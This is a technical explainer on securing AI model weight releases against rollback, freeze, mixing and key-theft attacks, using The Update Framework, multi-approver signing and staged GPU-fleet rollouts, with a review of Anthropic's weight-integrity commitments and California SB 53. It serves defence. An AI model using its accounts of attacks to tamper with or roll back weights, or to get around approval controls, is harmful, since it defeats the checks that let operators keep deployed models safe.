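Suppose a provider approved release 6 in September and release 7 in October, to fix a flaw that let users obtain harmful answers. An attacker who controls the storage, but has no signing key, has three options:

- **Rollback:** put release 6 and its genuine manifest where servers expect release 7.
- **Freezing:** hide release 7, so that servers looking for an update find nothing new and stay on release 6.
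- **Mixing:** give a server some parts of release 6 and some of release 7.

A manifest that covers the whole model prevents mixing within one set of files. But a replica (one running copy of the model) may span eight GPUs, each with its own worker process. If it restarts during a release change, four workers might verify their slices against release 6 and the other four against release 7. All eight checks would pass, and the mixed model would probably load because releases usually have the same structure. If release 7 is only a light revision, the answers might even seem reasonable.

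These problems can also arise by accident, when a server restarts from a forgotten cache or misses an update during repairs.

KServe's proposed signature policy leaves servers open to what Kliukovkin calls a "rollback/freeze attack". The Coalition for Secure AI's signing guidance doesn't cover rollback or expiry dates, so a provider could follow it exactly and still accept an old release. Pinning a digest in each server's configuration blocks old weights only if the configuration itself is up to date.

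### The Update Framework's four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for protecting software updates against these attacks. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF treats the files it protects as plain data, so a provider can use it for model releases too.

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. Every role signs a small file that has a version number and an expiry date. The key counts and lifetimes in this table are examples, because TUF lets each provider choose its own.

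| Role | What it signs | Use in a model fleet | Signatures needed | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many must sign | Decides who may approve releases | 3 of 5 | 1 year |
| Targets | The digest and size of each trusted file | Lists the approved releases | 2 of 3 | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets list | Ties a release to its quantised copies | 1 of 1 | 1 month |
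| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Confirms that a server has the latest snapshot | 1 of 1 | 1 day |

In a model fleet, the targets file serves as an approval list. It can give the digest of each release's manifest instead of naming every weight file.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority, for example by letting the quantisation team sign a second list restricted to files whose names begin with "quantised/". The snapshot then records which versions of the two lists belong together. Uptane, a TUF-based standard for vehicles, uses the snapshot to show which software images a repository released at the same time. A car's many small computers need compatible software, much as eight GPUs need slices of the same release.

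An automated process signs a new timestamp every day, so the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason for signing the snapshot with a different key, which the provider can keep offline.

### How a server checks for a new release

Suppose a server's last update left it with timestamp 900, snapshot 58 and approval list 41. At its next check, it does the following:

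1. It notes the time, which it will use for every expiry check in this update.
2. It fetches any newer root files, checks their signatures and the latest one's expiry date, and learns which keys to trust.
3. It fetches the timestamp, and rejects it if the signature is invalid, the version is below 900 or the date has passed. If the version is still 900, nothing has changed and the server stops here.
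4. It fetches the snapshot and compares its digest with the one in the timestamp. It also checks the signature and expiry date, and rejects the snapshot if any list has gone back to a lower version or disappeared.
5. It fetches the approval list and checks that the version matches the snapshot, that two approvers have signed it and that it hasn't expired.
6. It fetches the release's manifest, reading no more than the listed size, and compares the digest.

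If a check fails, the server discards the new file, stops the update and reports the failure. It can try again later.

A rollback attack fails because the old files have lower version numbers. A freeze attack works only until the timestamp expires, which limits it to a day in this example. An attacker can't combine an old list of quantised copies with a new approval list because the pair wouldn't match the snapshot.

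The rollback check depends on the server having a record of the versions it has received. A new Kubernetes pod that starts with an empty disk will accept any unexpired timestamp, including one from before this morning's release. The provider should therefore store the latest version numbers somewhere that outlasts the pod, such as the cluster's protected configuration.

Expiry dates also depend on a correct clock. An attacker who can set a server's clock back can make it accept an expired timestamp.

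### Changing a small fleet

TUF covers fetching and checking files, but the provider has to install them. Consider an invented fleet of four replicas, A to D, each spanning eight GPUs. They all run an FP8 copy of release 6, and the provider wants to move them to release 7. Both releases need approval during the change, because some replicas will still be running the old one:

| Approval list | Approved releases | Period |
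|---|---|---|
| 41 | 6 | Before the change |
| 42 | 6 and 7 | During the change |
| 43 | 7 | After every replica has switched |

While list 42 is current, an attacker could keep a server on release 6 without breaking any rule, so the change shouldn't take longer than necessary.

The provider then goes through these steps:

| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and sign | Two approvers confirm that the manifest's digest is the one in the test results | Don't sign; find out which files differ |
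| Quantise and sign | A second machine rebuilds the FP8 copy exactly, and the copy passes its safety tests | Don't sign; keep both outputs for investigation |
| Stage the files | Each server hashes the files as they arrive | Discard the bad file and try another source; halt the change if several sources fail |
| Verify every shard | Each GPU's slice matches its signed digest, and all eight workers report the same release | Keep the whole replica out of service and reload it |
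| Switch replica A | The replica answers a fixed set of test prompts correctly | Return all eight GPUs to release 6 |
| Test on limited traffic | Errors, refusals and answer quality stay within agreed limits | Send the traffic back to B, C and D, and halt the change |
| Widen to B, C and D | Each replica passes the same checks | Pause; if only one replica fails, look for a fault in that machine |
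| Remove old caches | Every server reports that it runs release 7 and has no copy of release 6 | Take the server out of service and clear its caches |

The provider should publish list 42 only after signing the quantised copy. The new snapshot then introduces both lists together, so no server will find an approved release without the FP8 files it needs.

Staging a new release should not change the old files. TUF has an option called consistent snapshots, which puts each file's digest in its name. Release 7 then can't overwrite release 6, and a server that began downloading release 6 before the change can finish. The FP8 copy of a 140 GB model takes up about 70 GB, so each replica needs that much spare disk space to hold both releases.

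The servers can fetch the files from central storage, a cache or one another. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, which applies TUF to software tools, explains that choosing a different mirror changes where the client gets the bytes but not what it trusts.

### Switching eight GPUs together

To switch replica A, the provider stops sending it new requests, lets it finish the ones in progress, and replaces the weights on all eight GPUs. The other three replicas carry the traffic in the meantime.

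Each worker then reports the manifest's digest, its position in the split and whether its slice passed. A coordinating program puts the replica back into service only after receiving eight successful reports with the same digest, one for each position. This catches the mixture of four old and four new slices, which would pass if each slice were checked separately. If seven workers load release 7 and the eighth can't, the replica must not serve with only seven workers. All eight should return to release 6 or stay out of service.

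Engines keep intermediate results from earlier conversations so that they don't have to process the same text again. Results kept from before the change were computed with release 6's weights, so the engine must clear them before release 7 answers any requests.

The provider could shorten the interruption by loading release 7 into GPU memory alongside release 6. This would take another 8.75 GB on each GPU, leaving less room for users' conversations.

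Once replica A is back, the router might send it 1% of requests at first, which is one per second if the fleet receives 100 per second. At that rate, replica A would take about six minutes to receive the 370 requests needed to catch a fault as common as Anthropic's routing error. The provider might want a much longer test for rarer faults. The router should also keep each conversation on one release, or users' complaints will be hard to trace.

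*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a similar approach for guardrails, the systems that detect attacks on language models. Its platform runs several versions side by side, so customers can switch gradually and go back easily. This is mainly meant to reduce the risk that an update unexpectedly changes what the guardrails flag and disrupts customers' work. A provider updating a language model faces the same risk, although switching replicas that span eight GPUs is harder than switching a small detection model.

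### Removing the old release

After all four replicas have switched, the provider should publish list 43, which no longer approves release 6, before deleting anything. A server that later finds release 6 in a forgotten cache will refuse to load it, as long as its loader checks the current approval list at every start and not just after a download.

The provider then has to clear several kinds of copy:

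- the original and quantised files on each disk;
- compiled programs made for the old release;
- weights that a separate program keeps in GPU memory between engine restarts;
- any copies that servers still offer to one another.

It should keep one copy of release 6 in an archive that the serving machines can't read, in case it needs to investigate a complaint or roll back to that release.

### Returning to old weights on purpose

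Suppose users report a serious fault in release 7. While list 42 is current, the provider can switch replicas back to release 6 immediately, because both releases are still approved. After list 43, the approvers have to sign a new list:

| Approval list | Approved releases |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7 |
| 44 | 6 |

TUF compares the version numbers of its own signed files, not of the models they describe. Servers that hold list 43 therefore accept list 44, even though it approves older weights. They still reject list 41 if an attacker sends it, although it approves the same weights as list 44.

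IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft standard for updating small devices, has a similar rule. It requires a rising sequence number to stop malicious actors from reverting firmware "against the policies of the relevant authority". Under that wording, the authority can still revert firmware on purpose. The draft allows the date and time to serve as the sequence number, so there is no need to keep a count. But if a signing machine's clock were wrongly set to 2030, devices that accepted its update might reject every correctly dated update until then.

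Keeping enough approvers on call is safer than signing list 44 in advance for an emergency, because anyone who obtained the signed file could use it to roll back the fleet. The approvers should also check why the provider replaced release 6. If it was to fix a security flaw, taking the model offline may be better than bringing release 6 back.

### Reusing checks for unchanged tensors

A new release may leave many tensors unchanged. If the provider signs a digest for each tensor, a server can compare the old and new digests and download only the tensors that changed. If a fifth of the 140 GB changed, the server would fetch 28 GB.

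When a tensor is unchanged, the server can skip the download, but it should hash its existing copy again before using it or rely on a system such as dm-verity that checks each read. The matching digest shows what the copy should contain, but somebody could have altered the copy since the last check. If a GPU can hash its whole share of the model in a third of a second, as estimated earlier, skipping the hash would save very little time.

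The server must compare the digests of the quantised tensors themselves, because a quantised tensor can change even when its source tensor does not. With simple FP8 rounding, an unchanged source tensor gives the same quantised tensor if the recipe and software are also unchanged. But with methods that need calibration, such as GPTQ, a change in an early layer can alter the quantised version of a later layer whose source weights stayed the same.

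This saves the most downloading when an update changes only a few layers. If further training has changed nearly every tensor, the server has to download nearly everything again.

### When someone steals a signing key

The damage depends on which key the thief has. The timestamp key is probably the easiest to steal. A thief who also controls the storage can use it to keep signing timestamps for snapshot 58, which hides release 7 until that snapshot expires. That could take a month in this example. The thief can't use the timestamp key to approve new weights.

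The thief could also sign a timestamp with a huge version number, such as two billion. Servers that accepted it would reject the genuine timestamp 901 as a rollback. This is a fast-forward attack in TUF's terminology. To recover, the provider uses the root role to replace the timestamp and snapshot keys. When servers detect that those keys have changed, they delete their stored timestamp and snapshot and accept lower version numbers again.

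The list needs signatures from two approvers, so a thief with only one approver's key can't approve a release. A thief with two of these keys can sign a list that approves tampered weights, but still has to get servers to accept it. TUF allows a snapshot to give only the version number of each list, without its digest. If the digest is missing, a thief who also controls the storage could send a false list 42 to servers that still have list 41. The provider should therefore include the digests, so that the thief would need the snapshot and timestamp keys as well.

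An attacker who steals enough root keys to meet the threshold can replace all the other keys, which makes recovery very difficult. TUF advises assuming that the attacker has taken over the affected machines. The provider has to install new root keys by a separate, trusted route.

After any smaller theft, the provider revokes the stolen key by signing a new root file that leaves it out. The new file needs signatures from enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones, so that servers can follow an unbroken chain from the keys they already trust.

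The approvers then sign a new approval list. Because the list identifies each release by the digest of its manifest, they can keep weights they still trust, but they have to review everything approved while the thief had the key. Revocation has no effect on weights already in GPU memory, so the provider has to compare each replica's weights with the new list and reload any replica that doesn't match.

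### Servers that miss an update

A server may return from months of repairs with outdated keys and release 6 in its cache. It first downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each one against the one before, so the provider must keep all its old root files available. The server then fetches the current approval list, finds that release 6 is no longer on it, and downloads release 7. It shouldn't answer any requests until it has finished.

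Someone has to carry the signed files into a cluster with no outside connection. Doing this every day would be impractical, so the provider might let the cluster's timestamps last 30 days. An attacker or a forgetful courier could then keep a new release from the cluster for up to 30 days before the servers raised an alarm.

Even in a connected fleet, every server's timestamp will expire if the service that signs timestamps fails for more than a day. TUF has the servers report the problem but lets the provider decide what happens next. Stopping every replica would turn a small fault into a complete outage, but ignoring the expiry would let an attacker keep the fleet on an old release indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to raise an alarm and let the replicas continue for a fixed period, such as three days. If the provider has withdrawn a release because it is dangerous, it should directly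 shut down the replicas running that release without waiting for anything to expire.

### Who may approve a release?

TUF can require signatures from two keys, but it can't verify that two different people made them. If one engineer holds both keys, or one automated pipeline can use both, a single break-in is enough to get both signatures. Each approver should keep their key on a separate hardware device.

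The approvers should also come from different teams, such as safety testing and deployment, and nobody who trained the model should be able to approve it alone. Requiring two of three signatures lets the provider continue if one approver is ill or loses a key.

The signing software should show each approver the test results for the exact digest on the list, including those for the quantised copy, because nobody can judge a release from its digest alone. Emergency changes should need as many approvers as routine ones. Otherwise, an attacker could fake an emergency to get a release through with fewer approvers.

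### What Anthropic has published

AI developers have two reasons for requiring several people to authorise an action. One is to stop anybody from stealing the weights, and the other is to stop anybody from changing them.

Anthropic's plans for multi-person control mainly concern theft. In October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page listed multi-party authorisation for access to model weights as a planned safeguard, citing the risk of exfiltration (theft by copying the weights out). The plan also called for records of how software packages were built, but it doesn't describe how people approve a model release. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard includes two-party authorisation and change management among the measures for protecting weights against non-state attackers.

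These controls can protect integrity as well, if they also apply to people and programs that can write to the weights. Other measures against theft don't protect integrity. For example, the limits on outgoing network traffic in the 2025 report make it harder to copy a large model out of the company but don't prevent anyone from altering it in place.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the concern that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training to sabotage the company's work or make the models serve their own goals. In April 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype that could link a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

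By October 2026 it had done so, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real users and checks that outputs come from the expected weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one very rare and harmless fault. This is useful evidence that a large developer can run such checks in production. But the roadmap doesn't explain how the prototype works, how much traffic it checks, how small a change it could detect or how many people must approve a release. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

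Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for unauthorised modification of models, and the internal controls would apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

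Anthropic also had a goal, retired in October 2026, under which its Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, permit a temporary internal deployment of a new model before its audit was finished. The company then had to complete the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable time. A provider could enforce a similar rule with a separate approval list that only internal servers accept and that expires after a few weeks.

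### What California law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification and transfer. If users can reach a model only through the company's servers, its weights are arguably still "unreleased", so this requirement would cover many deployed models. But it doesn't specify signed manifests, two approvers or any other method. Anthropic says its framework under the law covers how it protects model weights.

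The law also defines a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A modification that a developer found and reversed before anyone was hurt would therefore fall outside this part of the definition. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for further legislation, would count any unauthorised, deliberate and malicious modification of a covered model's weights, whether or not it injured anyone.
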